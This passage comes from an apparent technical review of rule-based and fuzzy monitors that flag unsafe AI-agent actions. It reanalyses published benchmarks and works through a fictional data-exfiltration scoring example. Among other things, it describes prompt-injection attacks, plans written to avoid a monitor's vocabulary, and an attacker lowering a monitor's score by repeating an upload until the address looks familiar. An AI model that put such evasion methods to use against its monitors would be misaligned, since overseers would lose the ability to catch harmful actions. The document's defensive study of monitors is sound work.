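| Score alone | 37.9% | 0% | 19.5% |
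| Rules and argument check | 94.2% | 4.0% | 36.7% |
| Rules, argument check and score | 94.2% | 4.0% | 64.1% |

Hossain and colleagues report that adding the score improves routing, raising the share of correct responses from 36.7% to 64.1%. This is the clearest published result in favour of grading for agents. The score doesn't detect any more unsafe plans. The reported F1 is 0.949 with or without it, though their error counts give 0.965.

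The whole gain comes from 35 plans that the score moved from "confirm" to "block". All 35 were labeled "block", and each had exactly one critical violation. A crisp rule that blocks any plan with a critical violation would have moved the same 35, but Hossain and colleagues don't test one. The rules-only version is a weak baseline because it apparently blocks only plans with two or more critical violations. In the full dataset, 235 of 428 plans are labeled "block", so a monitor that blocked everything would be right about 55% of the time.

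The crisp rule might even do better than the score. The full monitor caught 97 unsafe plans but chose the right response for only 58. Hossain and colleagues report that it handled every "confirm" and "revise" plan correctly, so the other 39 were probably plans it should have blocked. If some of them had one critical violation, the crisp rule would have blocked those.

The size of the benchmark is also unclear. Hossain and colleagues list 300 plans for training, 63 for choosing the cut-offs and 128 for testing, which makes 491, but the benchmark has only 428. The training and test plans already add up to 428, so the other 63 must overlap with them. If any of the 63 are test plans, the researchers chose the cut-offs partly on the plans they used for the final result. This would hardly affect detection, which was almost the same at every cut-off they tried, but it could make the routing look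 better than it is. They also list routing accuracies of 0.667 and 0.651 as test results, but no whole number of plans out of 128 gives either figure, while 42 and 41 out of 63 do.

A breakdown by type of risk also conflicts with the main results. It gives the rules alone an F1 of 0.273 on plans that access sensitive data, which corresponds to catching 3 of 19 such plans, and a score of 0 on nine multi-step plans. By these figures the rules would miss 25 unsafe plans, whereas the main table implies six. If the breakdown is right, the full monitor does detect more than the rules, but Hossain and colleagues credit the improvement on sensitive data to the argument check, which is also crisp.

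The score alone may have performed poorly mostly because of its cut-off. When Hossain and colleagues refitted a logistic regression on the same nine features as an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier, it caught 94.2% of unsafe plans, as many as the rules did. But nearly all of the benchmark's plans come from nine templates, so a classifier trained on some of the plans is tested on others that closely resemble them.

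### The same monitor on unfamiliar cases

R-Judge is a public collection of agent sessions labelled safe or unsafe. Hossain and colleagues report that, on 564 of these sessions, the full monitor had an F1 of 0.861 and the rules alone had an F1 of 0.849. The difference comes from seven more unsafe sessions that the full monitor caught, and it could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

It also probably has little to do with the score. Hossain and colleagues had added a crisp check for permanent grants of access, prompted by sessions such as one in which a user asked the agent to give a guest access to a smart lock from 2 to 3 pm and the agent granted it permanently. They report that this check raised the overall F1 from 0.848 to 0.861, about the same gain.

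Retraining the score on R-Judge had a larger effect, raising F1 from 0.848 to 0.892 on held-out sessions. This is the best sign in these tests that a graded score can improve detection. However, the retraining took several hundred labelled sessions from the same collection, and whether the false alarm rate rose can't be determined from F1 alone.

On AgentHarm, another public benchmark, the monitor's F1 was 0.591 with or without the score. The test contains 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones, often paired so that both use the same tools. Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor the tools but not the user's request. As a result, many pairs had identical features, which no score can separate. The monitor caught 70.5% of the harmful tasks, but its precision was 50.8%, so it must also have flagged about 68% of the harmless ones. Flagging every task would have given a higher F1, 0.667.

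The same problem affects the stress test, which consists of 200 plans written to avoid the vocabulary of the rules. The monitor's F1 was 0.881, but flagging every plan would have scored 0.904 because 165 of them are unsafe. The monitor chose the right response for 43.5% of the plans (48.5% according to a more detailed table in the same paper) and never chose revision, the right response for 40 plans.

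GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, judged these plans better, with an F1 of 0.956 and the right response for 55.5% of them. It took about 1.2 seconds per plan, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for the monitor. The delay adds up if an agent makes hundreds of tool calls, but it is minor compared with the damage from a deleted database.

### Rules against LLM judges

Two papers by Yang, both called *AgentTrust*, test nearly the same crisp rules on very different agent actions. Yang reports that the rules choose the correct verdict for 95.0% of actions in the paper subtitled *Runtime Safety Evaluation and Interception* (May 2026) and 48.1% in the one subtitled *A Self-Improving Trust Layer* (June 2026).

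The May monitor has 170 rules and a component that rewrites disguised commands in plain form before the monitor applies the rules. It can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, or refer it to a person. The 95.0% figure comes from 300 scenarios that Yang put together for the project. The rules reached 96.7% on another 630 scenarios, but only after Yang had patched the rules, so this isn't a test on unseen cases.

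For the June paper, Yang collected 189 new actions that had not been used to write the rules. A second person labelled them without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed well (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yang also reran the rules on the older scenarios under slightly stricter conditions, and they scored 94.7% and 95.4%, close to the May figures. The same rules scored 48.1% on the new actions.

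Yang explains the drop by dividing threats into two types. A lexical threat contains something recognizably dangerous, such as a command to erase an entire disk. A semantic threat looks like ordinary work and is dangerous only because of its purpose. For example, someone might read a stored password either to repair a service or to break into it. Just over half of the new actions are semantic threats, so the 48.1% reflects a deliberately hard mix as well as unfamiliar cases.

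Yang also wrote extra rules for cloud services, using a separate set of development examples, and had five language models judge the same 189 actions:

| Monitor | Exact verdict correct | False alarm rate | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| With extra cloud rules | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
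| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

A false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action, and a dangerous action counts as missed if the monitor allows it, even with a warning. The three strongest judges get about 84% right and make fewer errors of both kinds than the rules, so their advantage doesn't come from raising the alarm more often. None of the five blocked a harmless action outright.

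The test was small. The percentages fit 58 harmless and 87 dangerous actions, so Opus missed four dangerous actions and Sonnet missed two. Zero false alarms in 58 harmless actions is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 5%, and a rate that high would often interrupt an agent that works all day.

Yang concludes that no number of rules can extend detection from lexical to semantic threats. The results support a weaker claim, because the extra cloud rules improved accuracy in two categories that Yang classes as semantic, from 52% to 65% on network traffic and from 36% to 48% on automated software deployment. They brought no gain in three other semantic categories: databases, software packages and harmless-looking monitoring commands. Across all categories, the extra rules reduced missed dangerous actions from 46 to 29 without raising the false alarm rate, though they still performed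 far worse than the judges.

A judge can't separate cases with identical features either, but it can use a task description, a destination or an odd detail that no rule covers. A fuzzy rule can grade only what its designer chose to measure. For example, changing "sensitive file: yes" to "sensitive to degree 0.7" doesn't show why the agent opened the file.

The order reversed on the 630 older, familiar scenarios, where the original rules got 95.4% of verdicts right and the best judge got 91.0%. Yang also tested a combination in which the rules decided first and the judge could make a verdict stricter only if it was confident enough. With Sonnet as the judge, the combination raised accuracy to 98.3% and cut the number of missed dangerous actions from 21 to 3 out of 344, while the false alarm rate stayed at 2.1%.

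The judge's confidence is a graded score with a cut-off, so this is some evidence that grading helps decide when to act on a second monitor's verdict. In the May version, which consulted a judge on every action the rules didn't block, the false alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. But Yang also changed the judge between the two papers, set the cut-offs by hand for each provider, and reports only the best setting for each dataset, so the improvement can't be credited to the cut-off alone.

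The combination also depends on decent rules. On the 189 new actions, it reached about 78%, compared with 85% for the best judge alone, because its judge can only make verdicts stricter and so cannot cancel a false alarm from the rules.

### Scores that decide what gets a closer look

Running a strong judge on every action is slow and expensive, so some designs use a cheaper graded score to choose which actions to route to the judge. This scoring is close to fuzzy inference.

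Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, built such a monitor for agents that handle loans, insurance and payments. Before each tool call, it computes five signals from hand-set values:

| Signal | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Permission level of the tool | 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 or 0.80 |
| Known dangerous parameter | 0 or 0.85 |
| Unusual arguments, such as a large amount | up to 0.70 |
| Warning signs in the business records seen so far | up to 0.70 |
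| Unusual order of tool calls | up to 0.60 |

The risk of the call is the largest of the five. The user's messages get a similar score, and the larger of the two becomes the score of the step. Zadeh defined "or" as taking the largest grade, so the score is a fuzzy "or" of statements such as "the tool is powerful" and "the arguments are unusual". The method has no overlapping terms or combined outlines, and most of the signals change in jumps.

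Each step's score is the maximum of its signals, so weaker signals don't add to it. A call to a tool with a permission value of 0.80 scores 0.80 whether or not its arguments look unusual, because unusual arguments reach 0.70 at most. Jia and colleagues compensate by summing the last five step scores. If the sum is above 1.0, a strong judge (GPT-4o) examines the call, and otherwise a cheaper one (GPT-4o mini) does. In their example, an attacker presses for approval of a doubtful invoice and every step scores 0.22. The sum is 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after the fifth, which brings in the strong judge.

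Harmless work can build up a sum in the same way. Four tool calls at the 0.30 level add up to 1.20 even when nothing is wrong. The results suggest this happens often, because the score sent 20.3% of the steps in harmless cases to the strong judge and 19.8% of the steps in attacks. Jia and colleagues take the similar shares as a sign that escalation depends on the structure of the tool calls, not on whether a case is labeled harmless or an attack. That may be so, but a score meant to single out suspicious steps should send a larger share of the steps in attacks.

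They tested the monitor on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved | Calls to the strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added monitor | 38.3% | 41.1% | 0 |
| Cheap judge at every step | 26.2% | 35.5% | 0 |
| Strong judge at every step | 17.8% | 36.4% | about 630 |
| FinHarness, score picks the judge | 15.0% | 39.3% | 138 |
| FinHarness, strong judge at every step | 8.4% | 37.4% | 646 |

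The last two rows show the effect of routing. When the threat score determines which judge reviews each step, the strong judge is called nearly four fifths less often, but 16 attacks succeed instead of 9. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack does, and for an agent that can transfer money it may well not be. There is no comparison with a version that sends a random fifth of the steps to the strong judge, so we can't tell whether using the score works better than choosing any 138 steps at random.

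In another pair of rows, the full FinHarness set-up let through 8.4% of attacks and the plain judge 17.8%, with the strong judge used at every step in both cases. FinHarness gives the judge and the agent a list of the signals that have fired and reminds the judge of up to two relevant earlier steps. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these parts, but a list of named warnings may be more useful than the number computed from them. Before the agent had used any tool, the signals from the user's messages alone raised a warning in 53 of the 107 attacks and in only 3 of the legitimate cases. Most of those signals are either on or off, so a list of crisp rules could probably do the same.

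Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, use a more elaborate formula to help decide which actions of a coding agent get a closer review. The monitor rates each action on six points: the danger of the tool, the sensitivity of its target, the danger of the command, recent risky behaviour in the session, how far the setting is trusted, and signs that somebody has tampered with the agent's instructions. In the configuration used for the benchmarks, the score is

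base = 0.40 × max(tool, target, command) + 0.25 × session + 0.15 × trust risk

score = base × (1 + 0.70 × tampering ÷ 3).

A score counts as medium risk from 0.5, high from 1.2 and critical from 1.8. If the highest of the first three ratings is 2, the session rating is 1 and the trust risk is 0, the base is 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05, a medium risk. A tampering rating of 2 multiplies the base by 1.47, raising the score to 1.54, a high risk.

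The formula takes the maximum of the first three ratings because they often describe the same danger, and counting it three times would exaggerate it. It adds the session and trust ratings because they bring separate information. It then multiplies the result by a tampering factor, since altered instructions matter more when the action can do harm. A Mamdani system could express the same ideas in worded rules, but it would need many more of them. If the ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 3, as the division by 3 suggests, a crisp table with 256 rows would also give the same risk levels.

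Wang and colleagues call the score a basis for routing and auditing, "not the verdict", and fixed rules can settle a case or send it for review whatever the score. In one set of runs, the first tier screened all 8,310 events without a language model. A model then reviewed 1,036 of them (12.5%), and 114 (1.4%) went on to a more thorough review in which a model could look up further evidence. Together, these reviews took 86% fewer model calls than reviewing every event once. The counts don't separate attacks from harmless actions, so they show how much work the scheme saves but not whether it sends the right events for review.

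Across five agents, the complete system reduced the share of successful attacks from 34–50% to 9–15%, while the agents still completed 98.7% of ordinary tasks. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the score, because the published ablations keep it in place and remove two other components. Removing one raises attack success by 11.0 points, and removing the other raises it by 6.6 points. Nobody has tested the system with the score switched off, its weights changed, or a crisp table in its place.

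*AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing the risks of autonomous agents, scores each action in its context along several dimensions. It combines the weighted scores into one normalized number, which it uses to recommend safeguards. Like ClawSentry's formula, AURA produces graded scores without fuzzy sets, and its weights need the same kind of justification.

### Attacks spread over several steps

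Advocates of grading expect it to do best on attacks made up of small, individually harmless steps. FinHarness's running sum is designed for these, and a larger test with 856 attacks partly supports this design. Overall, 20.1% of attacks succeeded against FinHarness, compared with 24.1% against the cheap judge alone. FinHarness did much better on forged documents (7.1% compared with 32.1%) and emotional pressure (18.8% compared with 62.5%, though with only 16 attacks). It did worse on blunt injected instructions, with six of 24 attacks succeeding compared with two of 24 for the cheap judge. Jia and colleagues suggest adding a direct path that rejects such cases at once, much as industrial designers keep crisp rules for hard limits.

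A purely crisp method did at least as well on attacks that its designers wrote themselves. Hossain and colleagues put together 120 sessions, 95 of which become unsafe only when several steps combine. In one, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarizes it, and sends the summary to an outside address. When their monitor judged each step separately, it caught none of the 95. They then gave it a memory of the sensitive items already exposed, the permissions gathered so far, the number of repeated unsafe attempts and the total cost. With this memory, it caught all 95 and allowed all 25 harmless sessions.

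The improvement came from a rule with two true-or-false conditions, not from a new score. The monitor asks for confirmation when a step sends data after a sensitive item has been exposed. The perfect result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle other kinds of attack, because the same researchers wrote the sessions and the memory's rules. Even for sessions like these, the false alarm rate could be as high as 14%, because the test included only 25 harmless examples.

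## A fuzzy score for an agent's log, worked through

A Mamdani scorer for an agent's action log can be as small as the one for the plant, with two inputs and four rules. The example below scores sessions in which an agent reads data and then sends it somewhere. The sessions and their numbers are fictional, so they illustrate how the method behaves but are not evidence that it detects attacks.

### Choosing the inputs

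An action log contains few numbers that a fuzzy rule could use directly. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) lists what it records about its own coding agent: the user's prompts, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and the connections that a network filter allowed or denied. A scorer first has to turn such entries into measurements. Four measurements are naturally a matter of degree:

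| Input | One possible scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the data read | 0 for a public web page, 3 for internal notes, 6 for a customer contact list, 9 for a password or access key |
| Unfamiliarity of the destination | 10 for an address that none of the organization's agents has contacted, minus 1 for each earlier week in which one did |
| Call rate | 0 at this agent's usual rate, 10 at five times that rate or more |
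| Irreversibility | 0 for reading a file, 5 for a change that costs some effort to undo, 10 for a payment or a public post |

The first scale works only if somebody has labelled the organization's data. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's author mark whether the tool changes anything and whether the change is destructive. A draft proposal by GitHub and OpenAI would add labels for trust and sensitivity. The call rate needs a separate baseline for each agent, because thirty calls a minute may be normal for an agent that runs software tests and very odd for one that answers email.

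Irreversibility is hard to grade. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes, from read-only calls to effects such as disclosure, which no backup can undo. Sufi then rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Only 75 ratings matched the existing labels, and 67 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders might already have seen the change. *POLAR* (2026) uses a finer scale from 0 to 1, with lower values when undoing a call would leave some loss, but it needs the same kind of judgement for each tool.

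A crisp rule that requires confirmation before every irreversible call may be enough here. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared to be irreversible, so the rule would interrupt an average agent about eight times in 1,000 calls.

Irreversibility may also be more useful for choosing a response than for raising a score. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use it to decide which checks are available, such as a trial run for a reversible change or human approval for an irreversible one. In their simulation, using a single kind of check instead raised the share of sessions with a harmful side effect from 7.0% to 15.5% with the same amount of computation. They assumed, rather than measured, how well each check works.

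Other fields are better left crisp. An agent either has permission to write to a folder or doesn't, and a path is either on the forbidden list or not. Grading these facts would only let a low score elsewhere offset a clear violation. Known bad destinations are also better left crisp. OpenAI's example configuration blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com outright. An unfamiliarity score could miss that site because agents may contact it every week, even though anybody can read what they upload.

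A crisp rule can also cover the combination of reading and sending. Waghmare and Sufi's monitor requires approval when an agent that has read data is about to send something out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded sessions and linked 29 successful attacks to a specific action. The rule stopped all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing stopped 18. It required approval 1,904 times in the 1,209 harmless sessions, only nine more than the simpler rule. It stopped the 11 additional actions only because it treats fetching a web page as a possible way to leak data. A fuzzy scorer for agents should have to perform better than a rule like this one.

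### Three sessions

The worked example uses sensitivity and unfamiliarity. For a value x on either scale, "high" has the grade x/10 and "low" has the grade 1 − x/10. The rules and output triangles are the same as for the plant. The threat is high if both values are high, medium if only one is, and low if both are low. For comparison, a crisp monitor raises an alarm when either value reaches 8.

- In session A, a web page contains hidden instructions from an attacker. The agent follows them, reads a customer contact list (6) and uploads it to a file-sharing site that agents had used in four earlier weeks (6).
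- In session B, the agent reads an access key (9) and sends it to the company's own build server, which agents had used in nine earlier weeks (1). This is part of its job.
- In session C, a user asks the agent to send a contact list (6) to a mailing contractor, whose upload address agents had used in four earlier weeks (6).

In session A, both values are high to degree 0.6 and low to degree 0.4. The rule for "high" therefore has a strength of 0.6, and the other three have a strength of 0.4. The combined outline is level at 0.4 up to a threat of 0.7, rises to 0.6 at 0.8, and stays there. Its three parts have areas of 0.28, 0.05 and 0.12, with centres at 0.35, 0.753 and 0.9, so the score is

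(0.28 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.753 + 0.12 × 0.9) ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.54.

In session B, the rule for high sensitivity and low unfamiliarity gives "medium" with a strength of 0.9. The other rules have a strength of 0.1. The outline is symmetrical around the middle, so the score is exactly 0.50.

| Session | Values | Crisp limits at 8 | Fuzzy score | Product of the "high" grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (attack) | 6, 6 | silent | 0.54 | 0.36 |
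| B (harmless) | 9, 1 | alarm | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| C (harmless) | 6, 6 | silent | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The crisp limits flag B but miss A, while the fuzzy score ranks A first. The plant's rules also ranked two mild deviations above a single breach, which was wrong there because the pressure limit was a hard safety limit. This agent has to handle keys to do its work, so a sensitivity of 8 is not a hard limit for it.

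The scores for A and B differ by only 0.04, on a scale that runs in practice from 0.17 to 0.83. Multiplying the two "high" grades separates the sessions much more clearly, with 0.36 against 0.09, and takes one line of code. Zhang and colleagues found that a similar product, the probability that an action is wrong times the harm it would do, was a strong competitor to their own more elaborate method. In their simulation, 5.8% of sessions had a harmful side effect when they used the product to choose which actions to check, compared with 14.8% when they used the probability alone.

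An alarm for every fuzzy score above 0.50 is identical to the crisp rule "sensitivity plus unfamiliarity above 10". This is because the rule for two high values is stronger than the rule for two low ones exactly when the values add up to more than 10, and the outline then shifts towards "high". Sessions at (10, 0), (7, 3) and (5, 5) all score 0.50, although a designer might want to treat them differently.

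Worded rules do make this easy to change. If sending secrets to familiar hosts is routine, the designer can rewrite one rule so that high sensitivity and low unfamiliarity lead to a low threat. Session B then scores 0.27, and A stays at 0.54. The gap is now as wide as the product's. The new rule also lowers the score of an agent that copies passwords to an internal wiki readable by all staff. A reviewer could notice this problem by reading the rule.

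None of these methods can separate A from C, because the two sessions have the same values. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers unapproved agents on company computers, includes a recorded pair like this. An agent and a harmless process ran the same script with the same pattern of connections, so the only way to tell them apart was by the identity of the remote service.

Separating A from C likewise takes another input, such as where the destination address came from. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a tool-call argument resembles untrusted text the agent has read, and subtracts how closely it resembles the user's request. The result should be high in session A, where the address came from a web page, and low in session C, where the user supplied it. For recipients and other targets, this measure had an AUC of 0.71, so it would help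 but often be wrong.

### Where the membership functions come from

An expert might draw straight lines like those in the example. They are easy to read, since a sensitivity of 6 is "high" to degree 0.6, and anyone who disagrees can point to the number they would change. The lines also depend on who draws them, as Sufi's ratings of reversibility suggest.

Using percentiles of normal logs to set the scale makes the choice less subjective. Suppose an agent makes 4 calls in a typical minute and no more than 20 in 99% of minutes. "Fast" could then rise from 0 at 4 calls to 1 at 20, which makes 12 calls fast to degree 0.5. An operator can check those two numbers against the log. But "fast" then means "rare for this agent", and rare behaviour is not always dangerous. If an attacker was already active when the organization collected the logs, the scale also treats some of that activity as normal.

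Mortezaagha and Rahgozar also chose the ranges for their paper-screening rules from observed data. They replace any value outside a range with the nearest end of that range so that at least one rule always applies. In a security monitor, this would give an extreme reading the same grade as one at the edge of normal.

If there are enough labelled attacks, a program can fit the membership functions to them. It tries different start and end points for each slope and keeps those that catch the most attacks at a chosen false alarm rate. Fitting the score directly to labels of 0 and 1 would work badly, since this scorer never reaches either value.

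Fitting is the method most likely to make the rules hard to read. A program might find that "high" sensitivity works best when it starts at 5.8 and is complete at 6.1. That is almost a crisp limit at 6, and a reader who takes "high" to mean passwords and keys would misunderstand every rule that uses it. A designer can prevent this by fixing the order of the terms, setting a minimum width for each slope, and rounding the results to whole numbers before the final test. Any loss of accuracy from these restrictions is easy to measure.

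With a few dozen labelled attacks, a logistic regression is also less likely to overfit than the fuzzy system. On two inputs, the regression has two weights and a constant to fit, while a fuzzy system with two terms per input has eight start and end points.

### Updating the baselines

Unfamiliarity and call rate both depend on what is normal, and that changes, so a score with a fixed baseline will eventually flag ordinary work every day. In *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, Amazon Web Services recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent before relying on a baseline. It suggests updating the baseline weekly for agents that are still changing, and monthly or less often for stable ones.

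Regular updates let an attacker lower an action's score by repeating it. Suppose a hijacked agent uploads a contact list to the same new address once a week. The first upload has an unfamiliarity of 10 and scores 0.59. After four weeks the score is 0.54, and after nine it is 0.47, because the address has become as familiar as the build server. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes the same weakness in network monitoring, where statistical baselines can become less sensitive to anomalous behaviour that persists.

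One remedy is to let an address become familiar only after somebody has approved it. Another is to keep an old baseline alongside the current one and review any address whose score has fallen a long way. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a monitor for gradual changes in an agent's behaviour, adds new reference examples only from alerts that users have labelled, and runs its full test on both the old and the new set. This guards against careless updates, but users never see or label an attack that raises no alert.

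### Setting the threshold

To choose the cut-off, a designer needs labelled sessions that weren't used to write the rules, and a further set for the final test. To allow a false alarm rate of 1%, the designer can score 2,000 harmless sessions and place the cut-off so that at most 20 of them reach it. Ties complicate this because, with whole-number inputs, 11 of the 121 possible pairs score exactly 0.50, and lowering the cut-off to that value makes all 11 trigger alarms.

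Controlling missed attacks calls for a different calculation. Rahman and colleagues use conformal risk control, which sets a threshold from past cases and guarantees an average error rate on new ones. Let n be the number of labelled cases and k(τ) the number of manipulated cases that a threshold τ would allow. The method chooses the highest τ for which

(k(τ) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the error rate that the organization accepts. Suppose that the agent scorer has 199 labelled attacks and that α is 2%. Then (k + 1) ÷ 200 may not exceed 0.02, so k can be at most 3. The cut-off goes just below the fourth-lowest score among the attacks. The added 1 in each part of the fraction is a safety margin for small samples. It also sets a floor of 1 ÷ (n + 1), so 49 attacks could not support a guarantee below 2%.

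This example uses only attacks, whereas Rahman and colleagues' main results count manipulated and untouched cases together. In their benchmarks, 85% to 94% of the recipient fields were under attack, so the two ways of counting gave similar results. But if only one session in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that allows everything has an error rate of 0.01% across all sessions and easily meets a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues note that the combined error rate depends on how common attacks are, and describe the attacks-only version as a way around this.

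They also set a separate threshold for each kind of argument, such as recipients, credentials and message text. Recipients made up about 12% of the arguments in their data, so a 1% limit on the overall error rate could still allow an error rate of about 8% on recipients. In one test, a single threshold kept the overall error rate at 2.9% but allowed every manipulated recipient. A session score that combines many actions could hide rare but serious failures in the same way.

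The guarantee covers only manipulated arguments that get through, and the method can still greatly reduce how much harmless work agents complete. When the monitor rejected every call it flagged, agents completed 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 27.2% under a simpler threshold and 35.1% with no defence. When the monitor instead replaced the flagged value with a trusted one, agents completed 25.2%.

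The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones, and attackers have an incentive to break this assumption. When the attacker's exact text no longer appeared in what the agent read, a threshold fixed beforehand let through 4.8% of recipients on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought the average down to 0.04%, but the monitor then interfered with 84% of harmless arguments, because calibration can't fix a score that no longer separates harmful cases from harmless ones.

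Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule that limits the error rate with high probability, not just on average. They take only one action from each session because actions in the same session are not independent. Even with 40,000 labelled sessions, far more than most organizations could label, the rule needs a safety margin of about one percentage point.

### Accept, maybe or reject

Sessions A and C are a reason to use two cut-offs. The monitor could allow scores of 0.50 or less, refer those between 0.50 and 0.65 to an LLM judge or a person, and block anything higher. A and C would both go to the judge, who could see that only C had a request from the user. The cut-offs have to suit the scorer. *AURA*'s sample bands for agents approve anything below 30 out of 100 and refer anything at 60 or above to a person. A session at (7, 7) scores only 59 on the Mamdani scale, just short of referral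 under those bands.

Mortezaagha and Rahgozar's screening pipeline is a precedent for the middle band. A language model first turns each passage of a paper into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The pipeline then computes two inputs:

- the score, which is how closely the passage matches the description of what the review should include, minus how closely it matches the description of what it should exclude
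- the margin, which is how far the best-matching criterion is ahead of the second best

Nine rules turn these into a decision:

| | Small margin | Medium margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | accept | accept | accept |
| Medium score | maybe | maybe | accept |
| Low score | reject | reject | maybe |

In the table, the margin matters only when it is large and the score is not high. In one paper, the system accepted 11.7% of passages, rejected 74.2% and marked the rest "maybe". An LLM judge then read the passages above the cut-off. If the judge found the evidence insufficient, the pipeline kept the passage but lowered its grade or marked it as uncertain.

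The pipeline met 53 of 64 criteria across 16 papers, compared with 37 for a crisp version. But all 16 papers belonged in the review, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a system that accepted every paper would have met all 64 criteria. For an agent monitor, the test supports the layout of the three bands but not the claim that fuzzy rules choose among them better than crisp rules do.

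### An experiment that would test the design

A fair test would run several monitors on the same labelled sessions, with the same inputs, and set each cut-off to the same false alarm rate. The fuzzy rules would then face five comparisons, each of which isolates something different:

| Compare the fuzzy rules with | A difference would come from |
|---|---|
| the same rules with steps in place of slopes | graded membership |
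| crisp limits plus rules for pairs of inputs | the fuzzy design as a whole |
| logistic regression | hand-written rules in place of fitted weights |
| an LLM judge that sees only the input values | how the judge combines them |
| an LLM judge that reads the full log | information that the inputs leave out |

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports part of this experiment. The researchers tested logistic regression, other trained detectors and an LLM judge on two benchmarks, but no hand-written crisp or fuzzy rules. For a graded score, they asked an openly available model whether an action departed from the user's goal and used the probability of the answer "true". With a commercial model, they counted the flagged steps. The proposed test would need a similar score to set the judge's false alarm rate equal to that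 of the other methods.

In their results, one logistic regression had an AUC of 0.879, yet if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for each real one. Its precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions were difficult cases. The test should therefore include enough sessions like C, since having too few would make every monitor look better than it is.

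The test should also use a second benchmark. Detectors trained on the first benchmark did no better than chance on the second, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The LLM judge, which needed no training on either, reached 0.930. Inputs such as sensitivity and unfamiliarity might transfer better than tool names, but a detector that used only general features such as session length also failed.

The experiment needs a large number of attacks. If two monitors disagree on 15% of attacks and one catches 5 percentage points more, it takes about 470 attacks to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. People who have not seen the rules should write the attacks. To test ranking, the experiment should also record how many real attacks appear among each monitor's 100 highest scores. If the fuzzy scorer neither detects more attacks nor ranks cases better than logistic regression,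 the remaining reason to use it is that people may find its rules easier to check.

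## Evidence on whether people can read and check fuzzy scores

Checking a fuzzy score can mean reading a rule, predicting the score, or finding out why a score was wrong. Someone who can do one can't necessarily do the others. For example, most people would understand the plant's rule that one raised measurement means a medium threat, but few would predict from it that a 12% pressure deviation, which breaks a hard limit, scores lower than two mild deviations.

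Finding the cause of a wrong score can be difficult even with four rules. In session B of the agent example, the agent sent an access key to the company's own build server and scored 0.50. The rule for sensitive data and a familiar destination fired at 0.9, and the other three fired at 0.1. If an engineer deleted the rule that fired at 0.9 by mistake, the combined outline would be level at 0.1 across the whole scale, and the score would still be exactly 0.50. The mistake would show up in a printout of the rule strengths but not in the score.

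### How researchers measure interpretability

Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, distinguish readability from comprehensibility. Readability depends on how much there is to read, and comprehensibility on whether the words mean what the reader thinks they mean. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, make a similar distinction and apply it separately to the rules and the terms:

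| | Rules | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | number of rules and conditions | number of inputs and terms |
| Meaning | no contradictions, few rules firing at once | distinct terms that together cover every value |

Most researchers measure a fuzzy system's complexity by counting its rules. Gacto and colleagues consider the total number of conditions more informative, because it also reflects how long the rules are. The plant's scorer has four rules and eight conditions, while the expert-written system by Petliak and colleagues has 1,125 rules on five inputs, or up to 5,625 conditions. Researchers have not settled on a standard measure of how clear a system's meaning is.

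Alonso and colleagues list some common guidelines. An input should have three to five terms, and never more than nine. The terms should follow a natural order, and each should have at least one value that fits it completely. Every value should fit some term reasonably well, often to a degree of at least 0.5.

The plant's scorer fails the last of these. At a pressure deviation of 6.25%, "normal" and "raised" both have a grade of 0.375, so neither word describes the reading well. The agent scorer passes because its grades for "high" and "low" always add up to 1. But all four of its rules fire unless an input is exactly 0 or 10, which goes against the advice that few rules should fire at once.

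This conflict is hard to avoid because the overlap between terms that produces graded scores also makes several rules fire at once. If each input falls between two terms, two inputs activate four rules, five activate 32, and nine activate 512. Someone tracing a score would have to consider every active rule.

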